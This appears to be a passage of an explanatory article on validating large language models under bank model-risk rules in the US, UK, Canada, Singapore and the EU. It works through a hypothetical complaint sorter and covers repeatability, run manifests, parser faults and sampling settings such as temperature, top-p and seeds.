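# Reproducibility and independent validation of large language models under model-risk management rules

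## What model validation requires and how a language model differs from a credit score

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which card payments to block, and they have begun to use language models on the text that customers send them. A model can cause harm if it is wrong or if it is used for a purpose it does not suit. Model-risk management is the set of policies, tests, records and oversight that a bank uses to limit this harm. Its central part is validation, which means testing whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and identifying its limits.

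Supervisors and banks developed model validation on statistical models such as credit scores. A tester with the right files can usually analyze a credit score and rebuild it. A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, is much harder to analyze. Often the bank does not have a copy, because a vendor runs the model on its own machines.

### What counts as a model, and who tests it

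For fifteen years, US banks took their model-risk vocabulary from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, and the OCC announced the change to bank executives in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's replacement text, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), is also titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, so anyone validating a language model borrows its terms without being subject to it.

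The 2026 definition of a model is a "complex quantitative method" (or system, or approach) that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex" and divided a model into inputs, processing, and reports that present the estimates in a form managers can use. Each component can fail. For example, a correct estimate of default can still lead to bad loans if the columns in the report are mislabelled.

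Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit-card examination manual with text from March 2007, gives an example of misuse. A score developed only on prime borrowers is a poor guide to subprime borrowers, however well it works on prime ones. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text limits the harm to "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 guidance also included damage to a bank's reputation. The broader definition fits a model that handles complaints better, because its mistakes harm the customer first.

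The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it is approved. Developers know the most about a model, but they benefit from its approval. The agencies also observed that users seldom challenge a result that works to their advantage. A lending team, for example, has little reason to complain about a score that leads it to approve too many people. The agencies did allow developers to carry out some of the tests, provided that an independent party critically reviewed the work and ran additional tests.

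Firms that skip validation can face large penalties. In *Common Elements in Validation of Risk Models Used in Financial Institutions*, Lynch, Hasan and Siddique describe a 2018 case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed nearly $100 million in penalties on AEGON USA Investment Management and three Transamerica firms. The regulator said the firms had misled investors about their portfolio models, having launched products without first confirming that the models worked, without disclosing known risks, or both.

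A good validator needs more than separation. The agencies want "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Standing is the hardest of these to see on an organisation chart. In 2011 the agencies suggested looking for instances in which a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. The Federal Reserve's 2026 text puts still less weight on reporting lines and more on the rigour of the review.

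### The three parts of validation

The old and new guidance divide the work into the same three parts. Assessing conceptual soundness means judging whether a model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, or with known correct answers. Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use and checks whether it still performs as expected while products, customers and markets change.

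Lynch and colleagues trace these parts to an older dispute about what makes a model valid. Rationalists examined a model's premises and logic. Empiricists wanted every assumption tested against observation. A third camp, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, judged a model by its predictions, even if its assumptions were unrealistic. Conceptual soundness blends the first two views, and outcomes analysis comes from the third. Lynch and colleagues also cite the finance scholar Robert Jarrow's rule of thumb, which is to test all of a model's implications and every critical assumption, meaning one where a slight change would dramatically alter the conclusions. Following this rule requires a list of the model's assumptions. A language model has billions of internal numbers and no such list, so its validator ends up relying on Friedman's approach of judging a model by its predictions.

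Validators regularly use two techniques, back-testing and benchmarking. Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers did not use. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC distinguished it from testing on a holdout sample, which is data that the developers set aside while building the model. A holdout sample can come from the same years as the rest of the data, in which case testing on it doesn't show how the model would perform in a different economy. Benchmarking compares the model with another model or data source. A difference between the two needs explaining, but it doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark may be at fault.

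Monitoring also covers overrides, when staff reject the model's output and use their own judgement instead. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often means the model needs rebuilding.

### Rebuilding a credit score

When a bank has built its own credit score, the validator starts by obtaining the data and the code. According to the FDIC, a development sample normally includes at least 1,000 accounts that performed well, 1,000 that went bad and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned down. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the developer has to guess, using a procedure called reject inference. A validator with the data and code can examine the guess, replace it with a different one and see how much the score changes.

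Next the validator re-estimates the coefficients, the weights that the model attaches to each fact about an applicant. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) describes this replication of a model's logic, operations and testing as part of the validation team's ordinary work. A common form of credit model, logistic regression, computes the probability of default $p$ from facts $x_1, \dots, x_k$ about the applicant:

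$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Suppose the constant $b_0$ is −2, each missed payment adds 0.8 and each year in the current job subtracts 0.1. An applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job gets −2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.8, which the formula converts to a 31% chance of default. On ordinary data, logistic regression has a single best-fitting set of coefficients, so a validator who refits the model should recover −2, 0.8 and −0.1, to within rounding. If the coefficients differ, the data, the code or the documentation is not what the developer said it was.

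The validator then does a rerun, scoring the same applicants with the rebuilt model and comparing the results with those from the bank's live system. If the live system returns 34% for the applicant above, someone made a mistake in moving the model into production.

The last step is to compare predicted with actual defaults. The simplest check sorts borrowers into score bands and looks at whether delinquency rises as the predicted risk rises. A model can pass that check and still have its probabilities wrong: if 45 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 31% default, the ranking may be perfect while the bank charges too little for the risk. Lynch and colleagues recommend a regression that catches this. The validator fits

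$$\text{actual} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{predicted} + \text{error}$$

and tests whether $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ together. Any other result points to a systematic bias in the forecasts.

Many credit scores cannot be validated this fully. Bureau scores are largely confidential, and the FDIC noted that vendors sometimes refuse to share formulas or code and supply a third party's validation report instead. It told examiners to scrutinize banks that accept a vendor's industry reputation as proof. Results are also slow to arrive, since the widely used FICO scores rank people by their likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. Secrecy and delay were therefore familiar problems well before language models. But validators could generally count on the same applicant data and formula producing the same score, and on everyone agreeing when a borrower had defaulted.

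### What a language model does, and which steps it obstructs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{all tokens so far})$$

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. For example, the text so far might be a customer's complaint followed by the question whether to escalate it, and the model might give 62% to a token that begins the answer "escalate" and 35% to one that begins "do not escalate". If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer is "escalate". If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, the answer is "do not escalate" in roughly one run in three. The method depends on settings that the bank might not control.

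*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo (2025), lists randomness in this selection step among the reasons why a validator may fail to replicate a model's output exactly. The 62% also differs in kind from the credit model's 31%. It is a probability about which words come next, not an estimate from past escalations, so a validator cannot read it as the chance that the complaint is serious without checking it against labelled cases.

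The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's billions of parameters, the equivalent of a credit score's coefficients, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. Pretraining therefore obstructs the first two steps, obtaining the data and re-estimating the coefficients. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the data, because there are petabytes of it. Even if a vendor handed everything over, rebuilding the model would be impractical, since training a large model costs far more than any validation budget.

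Assessing conceptual soundness is also different for a language model. With a credit score, the validator asks why the developer chose its variables. That question doesn't apply to a language model because its developer chose none. As Breeden (2025) points out in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, the developer built the model to predict text in the broadest possible range of contexts, not for a particular task. A bank that uses it to sort complaints therefore has to argue, mostly from tests, that a general predictor of text will do this well. The OCC had recognized this difficulty with earlier kinds of AI. *Model Risk Management*, a handbook booklet for examiners that the agency withdrew in 2026, acknowledged that the theory and logic of such models may not be transparent enough for the usual review.

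Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as past complaints labeled with the correct decision. If the bank did the fine-tuning, its validator can inspect the examples and perhaps repeat the training. This restores part of the re-estimation step, although the starting point is still the vendor's model.

The bank writes the prompt, the instruction that goes in with each complaint, and the validator can read all of it. But the bank did not use a fitting procedure to produce the prompt, so the validator has nothing to re-estimate, and Breeden warns that small changes in the prompt's design can significantly alter the output. The natural replacement for re-estimation is sensitivity analysis, long used for credit models, in which the validator changes the input slightly and checks whether the output changes more than it should.

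Some systems also search a collection of documents, such as the bank's complaints policy, and insert the relevant passages into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Breeden thinks it makes validation easier because it ties the answers to sources the bank has approved. That seems right for checking an answer against its source, but it complicates the rerun, because if the bank edits the policy on Tuesday, Monday's complaint no longer produces the same prompt.

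Finally, the bank usually reaches the model through a vendor's interface, sending text over a network and receiving text back. The validator gets no code or parameters and may not learn when the vendor changes something, which puts the rerun in doubt as well. For closed vendor models, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011 that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Breeden proposes that banks document what they control, mainly the prompts and fine-tuning data, and stop trying to audit the vendor's model. This is a sensible division of labour, but documenting the bank's part provides no evidence about the vendor's model, which the validator can judge only by its outputs.

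So the last step, comparing outputs with correct answers, carries over best to language models, though it changes too. Lynch and colleagues note that a loan default is directly observable. But somebody has to judge under a policy whether a complaint deserves escalation, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

### Repeating an answer, reproducing a finding and being right

A hypothetical bank illustrates the remaining distinctions. It uses a hosted language model (one run by a vendor) to decide which customer complaints to escalate to a specialist team. To validate the model, staff have given 1,000 past complaints the correct label, "escalate" or "do not escalate", and 100 of them need escalation. The bank requires at least 90% accuracy, so the model must match the staff's labels on at least 900 complaints.

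Repeatability means that the same system gives the same output when run again under the same stated conditions. Reproducibility means that another team, working from the documented materials, obtains the same findings. Writers on the subject often use the two terms interchangeably. Both are distinct from correctness, and any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the model gives different answers from run to run on about thirty borderline complaints. Each run still gets about 930 of the 1,000 right, including nearly all the serious ones. A second team that follows the documentation finds the same, so only repeatability has failed.

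Or suppose that the model gives the same answers every day, and that 930 of them are right, but the validator's report leaves out the prompt. The second team writes its own prompt from the description and measures 86%. The finding is not reproducible because the report is incomplete, even though the model is fine.

If the model answered "do not escalate" to every complaint, it would give the same wrong answer all hundred times it was sent a complaint about a stolen pension payment, and a second team would reproduce its results exactly. It would also pass, because it would be right about the 900 complaints that needed no escalation, which is exactly 90%, despite missing all 100 that did. Lynch and colleagues advise judging a forecast by how much its errors harm the person who uses it, because an error in one direction can do far more harm than an error in the other. At this bank, a needless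 escalation takes a few minutes of a specialist's time, while a missed one can leave a customer without their pension.

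## Finding out which supervisory rules cover the model

The bank in the complaints example chose its own 90% requirement. Supervisors rarely set pass marks for models, but they decide which systems a bank should treat as models, how independent the tester should be, and what happens to a bank that ignores their guidance. These decisions vary with the country and the bank's size. In the United States, they also depend on whether the system counts as generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. A validator has to settle these points first, because they determine how much testing supervisors expect from the bank.

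### The US guidance of April 2026

Three agencies issued the guidance of April 17, 2026, each with its own cover document, so the same text goes by different numbers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the cover letter known as SR 26-2. It replaced a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering and the 2011 guidance, known to most people in banking as SR 11-7. A bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 as a requirement therefore cites a withdrawn document. The OCC sent the new text to national banks with Bulletin 2026-13, which also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The FDIC adopted the new guidance the day it was issued, though it had not adopted the 2011 guidance until 2017.

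The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition of a model first among the changes. Suppose the bank is choosing among four ways to sort its complaints. A fixed rule that escalates anything containing the word "pension" or "fraud" is not covered by the guidance, because it has no statistical theory behind it. A logistic regression that turns word counts into a probability of escalation is covered if the method is "complex", a word the agencies don't define. A small neural network trained on past complaints to produce the same probability is AI but not generative AI, and it is covered too. The hosted language model is not covered, because the agencies excluded generative AI by name. All four could make the same decision about the same complaint, so coverage depends on the tool and hardly at all on what is at stake for the customer.

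The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Sullivan & Cromwell slightly overstate this by describing $30 billion as a threshold for applicability. The agencies add that the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that uses dozens of automated scores to lend online across the country would be an obvious example. The OCC tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to these limits. In 2025, it had already told them that its earlier guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

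Within a bank, the amount of work depends on how much each model matters, which the Federal Reserve text calls materiality. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, and a bank can measure it by portfolio size. Purpose ranks models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk above the rest. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. A complaint sorter would rank low on this scale because it has no loan portfolio attached and calculates no capital. A bank that uses the scale for language models should add a measure of harm to customers. Otherwise, it will apply little scrutiny to a system that can lose a report of a stolen pension.

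### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies wrote that failing to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means formal findings that examiners issue to a bank's management and that the bank must fix. An examiner therefore cannot issue one merely because a bank lacks the kind of validation report the guidance describes.

Under an exception in a footnote to that sentence, the Federal Reserve and its partners can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Suppose a customer writes to say they did not make a debit-card payment. Federal rules on electronic payments generally give the bank ten business days to investigate, or longer if it provisionally refunds the money. If the model marks the letter "do not escalate" and the letter sits in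 a general queue for a month, the bank has probably broken those rules. The examiner can act on the missed deadline without mentioning model risk.

Examiners have also become less likely to criticize a bank over paperwork alone. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies adopted new standards directing examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. This matters for reproducibility, which depends on documentation. If a bank measures 93% accuracy and then loses the prompt it used, it has a serious validation problem, but examiners applying the new standards might not criticize the bank for it.

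The guidance contains nothing on reproducibility. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. The 2026 text has a much shorter passage, which recommends adequate documentation to help operations continue, track recommendations and exceptions, and support repairs to a model. A bank could meet all of these aims without recording enough for a second team to repeat a test.

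The agencies still expect validation to come before a model's first use in general. If an urgent business need requires using the model first, the Federal Reserve text recommends telling the people affected about its limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use until it is validated. The principles still apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or method, and either the bank's own staff or outsiders may carry out the validation. A bank can use this advice when it buys an ordinary credit score, but the advice does not directly address renting a language model.

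### What footnote 3 excludes, and what it leaves to the bank

The guidance excludes language models in its third footnote. The agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and place both outside the scope. Agentic AI means systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, without a person directing every step. For any tool the guidance does not cover, the agencies say a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. The principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

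The middle sentence is easy to miss because the OCC bulletin states the exclusion twice and omits that sentence both times. The full footnote suggests that the agencies have not told banks how to control the excluded systems but expect them to work it out. A manager who read only the bulletin could conclude that a language model needs no controls.

In practice this makes the bank's internal policy the most important document. If the policy requires independent validation of every automated system that affects customers, the complaint model needs one. But many model-risk policies use the supervisors' definition of a model to set their scope. If a bank updates its definition to match the April text and changes nothing else, its language models will no longer be covered by that policy and may not be covered by any other. The validator should ask for the current policy, check whether its definition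 covers the language model, and, if it doesn't, find out who is responsible for the model instead.

The agencies did not define generative AI in the guidance, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers some models, including the complaint model. That model is generative, but the bank allows it only two answers and uses it as a classifier. The footnote excludes generative "models" without mentioning how a bank uses them, so the natural reading is that the guidance does not cover this one. The opposite reading isn't absurd, so the bank should record which one it has adopted and why.

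Systems that combine a language model with a conventional model are harder to classify. A bank might use a language model to extract each applicant's income from payslips, then feed that figure into a conventional credit score. The guidance covers the credit score, and under the Federal Reserve text, testing a model includes assessing the quality and relevance of its inputs. If the language model reads a monthly salary of $4,000 as a weekly one, that is a data error for the credit score's validator, even though the language model caused it. So part of the language model's performance comes back within the guidance, because it affects the quality of another model's inputs.

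In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) was still quoting that promise on June 12. The request would ask the public for evidence and opinions, but bringing language models into the guidance would require a further change to it.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

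One agency, the OCC, has since introduced a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business, in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, November 4, 2026). Following an executive order published in October, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary tools such as complaint sorters, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

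The OCC wrote its framework for bank examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and nothing in it creates an enforceable standard. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) agrees, but adds that banks can learn from it what examiners may consider. This reading seems right, because a list of questions an examiner may ask is useful to a bank even if the bank has no duty to follow it.

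The OCC connects the framework to the April guidance in its first footnote. The guidance covers only AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to the generative and agentic kinds. One of the framework's sixteen components extends model-risk management to these systems. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of that component, certain model-risk principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring AI. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of a mistake and to how fast the system changes. It may also account for non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and for reliance on vendor models that change continuously.

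Those last two features are what make a language model hard to validate, so it is useful that the OCC names them. But "adapt" could mean more review or less. An examiner might reason that a model with varying answers needs several runs on every test complaint, and that a model the vendor updates each month needs retesting each month. A bank might argue for a lighter review because nobody can rerun last month's version. The examiner's reasoning fits better with the framework's main principle, under which the OCC lists "more independent validation" among the things a higher-consequence use may warrant. That phrase could itself mean either more validation or a more independent validator.

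By the same principle, the OCC suggests that banks rank AI systems by their possible consequences, how much authority they have and how closely people supervise them, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This approach suits complaints better than the April guidance's measure of materiality, which starts from the size of the portfolio.

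Morrison Foerster reports that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on materiality. The monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and it allows for the variability that a bank expects from the system. An examiner who follows the framework therefore has a reason to ask separately about the serious complaints, because a model can miss all of them and still reach the bank's 90%.

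The documentation points are useful but incomplete for anyone who wants to repeat a test. Before launch, and after any material change, a bank may record what the system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach and when a person has to step in. Under data governance, Morrison Foerster includes new data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. Keeping those would preserve much of what a second team needs, but the team would also need a record of which version of the vendor's model produced the outputs, and with which settings. Documentation and auditability are also a separate component, which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls continue to work.

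The OCC issued the framework alone, and it supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State-chartered banks have different examiners.

### State examiners and the questions banks already face

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the umbrella group for those agencies published a playbook of questions, documents to request and risk tiers for examiners. A state bank that is below the $30 billion line and uses an excluded technology can therefore still face an examiner with prepared questions about it. Both the playbook and the OCC's framework are tools that examiners may use, and neither adds language models to the April guidance.

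Federal examiners had started asking banks about AI before either document existed. In June, PYMNTS relayed a Reuters report that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking during routine examinations whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorization, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards. The supervisors reportedly only wanted to better understand how banks use AI. By October the tone was more urgent. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they relied on AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

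Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe questions about security, vendors and control. Neither mentions an examiner asking how often a model gives the same answer twice, or who tested its accuracy. A bank could prepare for all the reported questions and still not know whether its complaint model works. The vendor questions do overlap with validation, because a bank that can't identify the subcontractor running its model probably doesn't know which version it tested.

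### The United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and the European Union

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published Supervisory Statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in 2023. It took effect on May 17, 2024, for banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. It does not cover smaller firms without that permission.

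The PRA's definition of a model is much wider than the American one. It includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that returns only the word "escalate" can count as a model. The PRA made no exception for generative AI. One of its five principles covers independent validation, which should challenge both the development and the use of a model. Firms also have to put a named senior manager in charge of the framework. The PRA's supervisory statement sets expectations and is not itself a binding rule, but the PRA, unlike the American regulators, did not promise that firms could ignore it without criticism.

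The PRA is also unusually direct in expecting development records from which an independent expert could understand the model and replicate both its parameter estimation and its results. With a hosted language model, nobody outside the vendor can replicate the parameter estimation, but others can still replicate the results if the bank has recorded enough about its own tests. The PRA also expects firms to satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as their own models, and to validate their own use of it. With a general-purpose language model, the bank can validate its own use far more easily than it can satisfy itself about the vendor's validation.

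Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), went further by explicitly including AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The definition appears in its revised Guideline E-23, *Model Risk Management*, which OSFI published in September 2025 and which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated financial institutions generally, including insurers, whereas the 2017 version was for deposit-taking institutions. OSFI expects people who were not involved in developing a model to review it, and to review riskier models more intensively. Neither OSFI nor the PRA specifies how closely a second run must match the first, so a bank in either country has to choose its own tolerance and justify it.

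The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) chose to address AI separately. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed guidelines for AI risk management, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would have a twelve-month transition period after the final version is issued. MAS guidelines are statements of good practice and a breach is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. The proposed controls include evaluation and testing before deployment, in proportion to the risk of the use. An earlier MAS paper, published in December 2024 after a review of banks' practices, described banks that independently validated only higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest.

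The European Union's AI Act differs because it is legislation with fines attached. For most businesses, its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A language model that scores loan applicants falls within the list just as a logistic regression does. A bank that repurposes a general-purpose system for credit scoring can also acquire the heavier duties of a "provider", the Act's word for the party that develops a system or puts its name on it.

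Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk credit system must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and show that the system performs consistently, at a suitable level of accuracy, throughout its life. Logs help a second team trace what happened, but the Act does not require the system to give identical answers when rerun. It also does not require the independent validation that bank supervisors want, since providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity.

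As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Many older guides give only the 2026 date, so a lender should take the date from the current consolidated law.

### The complaint sorter in three countries

Suppose first that the complaints bank is a US national bank with $80 billion in assets. It is large enough for the April guidance, but the guidance does not apply to its model because the model is generative. The OCC's examiners may still ask about the model under their own framework, and the bank has to determine the controls through its own governance. Neither document requires the bank to appoint an independent validator, though its own policy might.

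The OCC's three ranking factors give the bank a reasonable way to decide. The sorter has little authority, because it cannot move money or write to customers. Supervision is good for the complaints the model escalates, since specialists read all of them and would notice a needless escalation within minutes. But if nobody reads the rest, a missed pension theft goes unnoticed. The consequences and the supervision therefore make a fairly strong case for independent validation, even though no US supervisor requires it. If the bank replaced the language model with a small trained classifier that produced a probability, the same task would probably fall under the April guidance, which advises validation and monitoring. Even then, ignoring that advice would not by itself bring criticism.

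If the bank were in the UK and had permission to use internal capital models, the sorter would count as a model under SS1/23, because the PRA accepts qualitative outputs. The bank would have to list it, assign it to a risk tier and arrange independent validation in proportion to that tier. Its records would have to be detailed enough for another expert to replicate the 93% accuracy figure, so losing the prompt would be a failing under the PRA's statement. A small building society running the same model without such permission would fall outside SS1/23, though it would still have to meet the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on handling complaints.

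In Canada, the revised E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027. From then, AI methods expressly count as models and OSFI expects an independent review. A bank that validates the sorter in December 2026 will presumably still be using it when the guideline takes effect about five months later. To avoid doing the work twice, the bank should validate to the new guideline in December. The vendor may well have replaced the model by May, so the bank should also keep the evidence in a form that a reviewer can use then.

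## Fixing and recording the system to be tested

Before a bank saves evidence for a reviewer in May, it has to decide what the evidence should describe. The vendor's model is only one part of the system. When a complaint arrives, the bank's software puts it into a prompt, perhaps with passages from the complaints policy, and sends the prompt to the vendor with some settings. The model writes a reply, and a parser, a small program that extracts the decision, stores "escalate" or "do not escalate". A change to any of these parts can change the stored decision, so the validator has to test them together.

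A faulty parser can ruin a test by misreading the model's replies. A parser that searches for the word "escalate" will also match "do not escalate" and record every decision as an escalation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a less obvious fault in a study that ran language models repeatedly on two invented financial tasks. When the parser found no permitted decision in a reply, it filled in the last label on its list, and the logs did not show which labels came from the model and which from the parser. At the complaints bank, the last label would be "do not escalate", so an empty reply about a stolen pension would be recorded as a decision to leave the complaint in the queue.

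Replies are sometimes empty because many current models reason at length before they answer, and the vendor counts this reasoning towards the maximum length of the reply. A developer who expects a three-word answer might well set a low maximum, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, such a request can run out of tokens before the model writes any of its answer. The safest parser accepts only the two exact labels and records anything else as "no valid answer", for a person to read.

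Tools and retrieved documents are also part of the system. Suppose a later version of the sorter can look up the customer's account. If the validator repeats the test a month later, the account may have changed, and a different decision might be correct. Khatchadourian therefore separates a live rerun, in which the system calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies saved tool responses. A replay is a repeated run under a stated configuration, followed by comparison with the retained record. If the model makes a tool call that it didn't make in the original run, there is no saved response to supply, so the tester needs a rule for that case.

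### The run manifest

A run manifest records everything needed to repeat a run. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) recommends recording the prompt, model version, settings, tools and permissions before the run starts and keeping them fixed until it ends. Someone who writes the manifest afterwards tends to describe what they meant to run, which may differ from what they ran.

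For each run in *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) logged the versions of the operating system, software libraries and vendor's interface (API), as well as the settings and a digest of the model. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. They also recorded the version of the document collection and the passages used, so that a bank could replay a decision months later. With a hosted model, the bank can do this only if the vendor still offers the model.

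For the complaint sorter, a short manifest might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | CS-041, December 3, 2026, 09:10–09:52 UTC |
| Model | Vendor's exact ID for the version of September 15, 2026; no alias |
| Route | Vendor's own API, October 2026 version; client library 2.0.0 |
| Prompt | Version 12, full text and digest saved |
| Documents | Complaints policy version 7; passages sent with each complaint saved |
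| Tools | None |
| Sampling | Model does not accept temperature, top-p, top-k or seed; none sent |
| Reply settings | Reasoning effort "medium", set explicitly; maximum 4,000 tokens; no fallback model |
| Parser | Version 3; two exact labels, otherwise "no valid answer" |
| Test data | 1,000 complaints, version 2, with digest; labels final on November 14, 2026 |
| Hardware | Vendor does not disclose it |
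| Saved output | Every request as sent and every reply as received, including errors and retries |

The prompt entry needs the full text because a digest can show that a prompt has changed but not how. The bank should also keep the text in its own files. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its systems, and set November 30, 2026 as the feature's shutdown date. If a manifest contained only a stored prompt's ID, the bank could no longer rely on that ID to find out what it had tested.

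The last entry is useful even if nobody can run the model again. A second team can use the saved replies and the labels to recalculate the 93% accuracy figure and check the parser's output, but it can't find out whether the model would give the same replies today.

### How the software picks each token

The manifest's sampling entry covers the settings that control how the software chooses each token. The model's probabilities for the next token begin as scores, which the software converts with this formula:

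$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, and the second about 27%. At a temperature of 0.2, dividing by $T$ turns the scores into 10 and 5, and the probabilities become about 99.3% and 0.7%. The model computes the same scores in both cases, but the lower temperature widens the gap between them.

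The software then makes its random draw. Raschka (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The capital of Germany is", for which "Berlin" would come up in most of 10,000 draws. A low temperature makes other answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If all 1,000 complaints had the scores above, the software would still choose the less likely answer for about seven of them at a temperature of 0.2.

Sampling divides the tokens' scores by the temperature, so software usually treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs, which can reverse the order of the two leading tokens if they are almost tied. Greedy decoding can also fail outright. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that Anthropic discovered in December 2024 that one of its systems occasionally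 dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero.

Two other settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. With top-k, the software keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. With top-p, it keeps the most probable tokens, just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability. In the earlier complaint, the model gave 62% to "escalate" and 35% to "do not escalate". At a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps both, which total 97%, and rescales them to 64% and 36%. At 0.5, it keeps only "escalate", which for this complaint is the same as greedy decoding. AWS's *Request and Response*, a page from Amazon's cloud business on older Claude models, gives a default top-p of 0.999 and advises changing either temperature or top-p, but not both.

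A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. For example, each draw might be a number between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.62 gives "escalate" and anything from 0.62 to 0.97 gives "do not escalate". A seed that produces a draw of 0.65 then gives "do not escalate" every time, as long as the probabilities stay the same. If a change by the vendor raises the probability of "escalate" to 0.66, the same draw gives "escalate". The order of the requests can matter too. If the software sets the seed only once for the whole file, inserting a complaint at the top gives every later complaint a different draw.

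### Which settings vendors still offer

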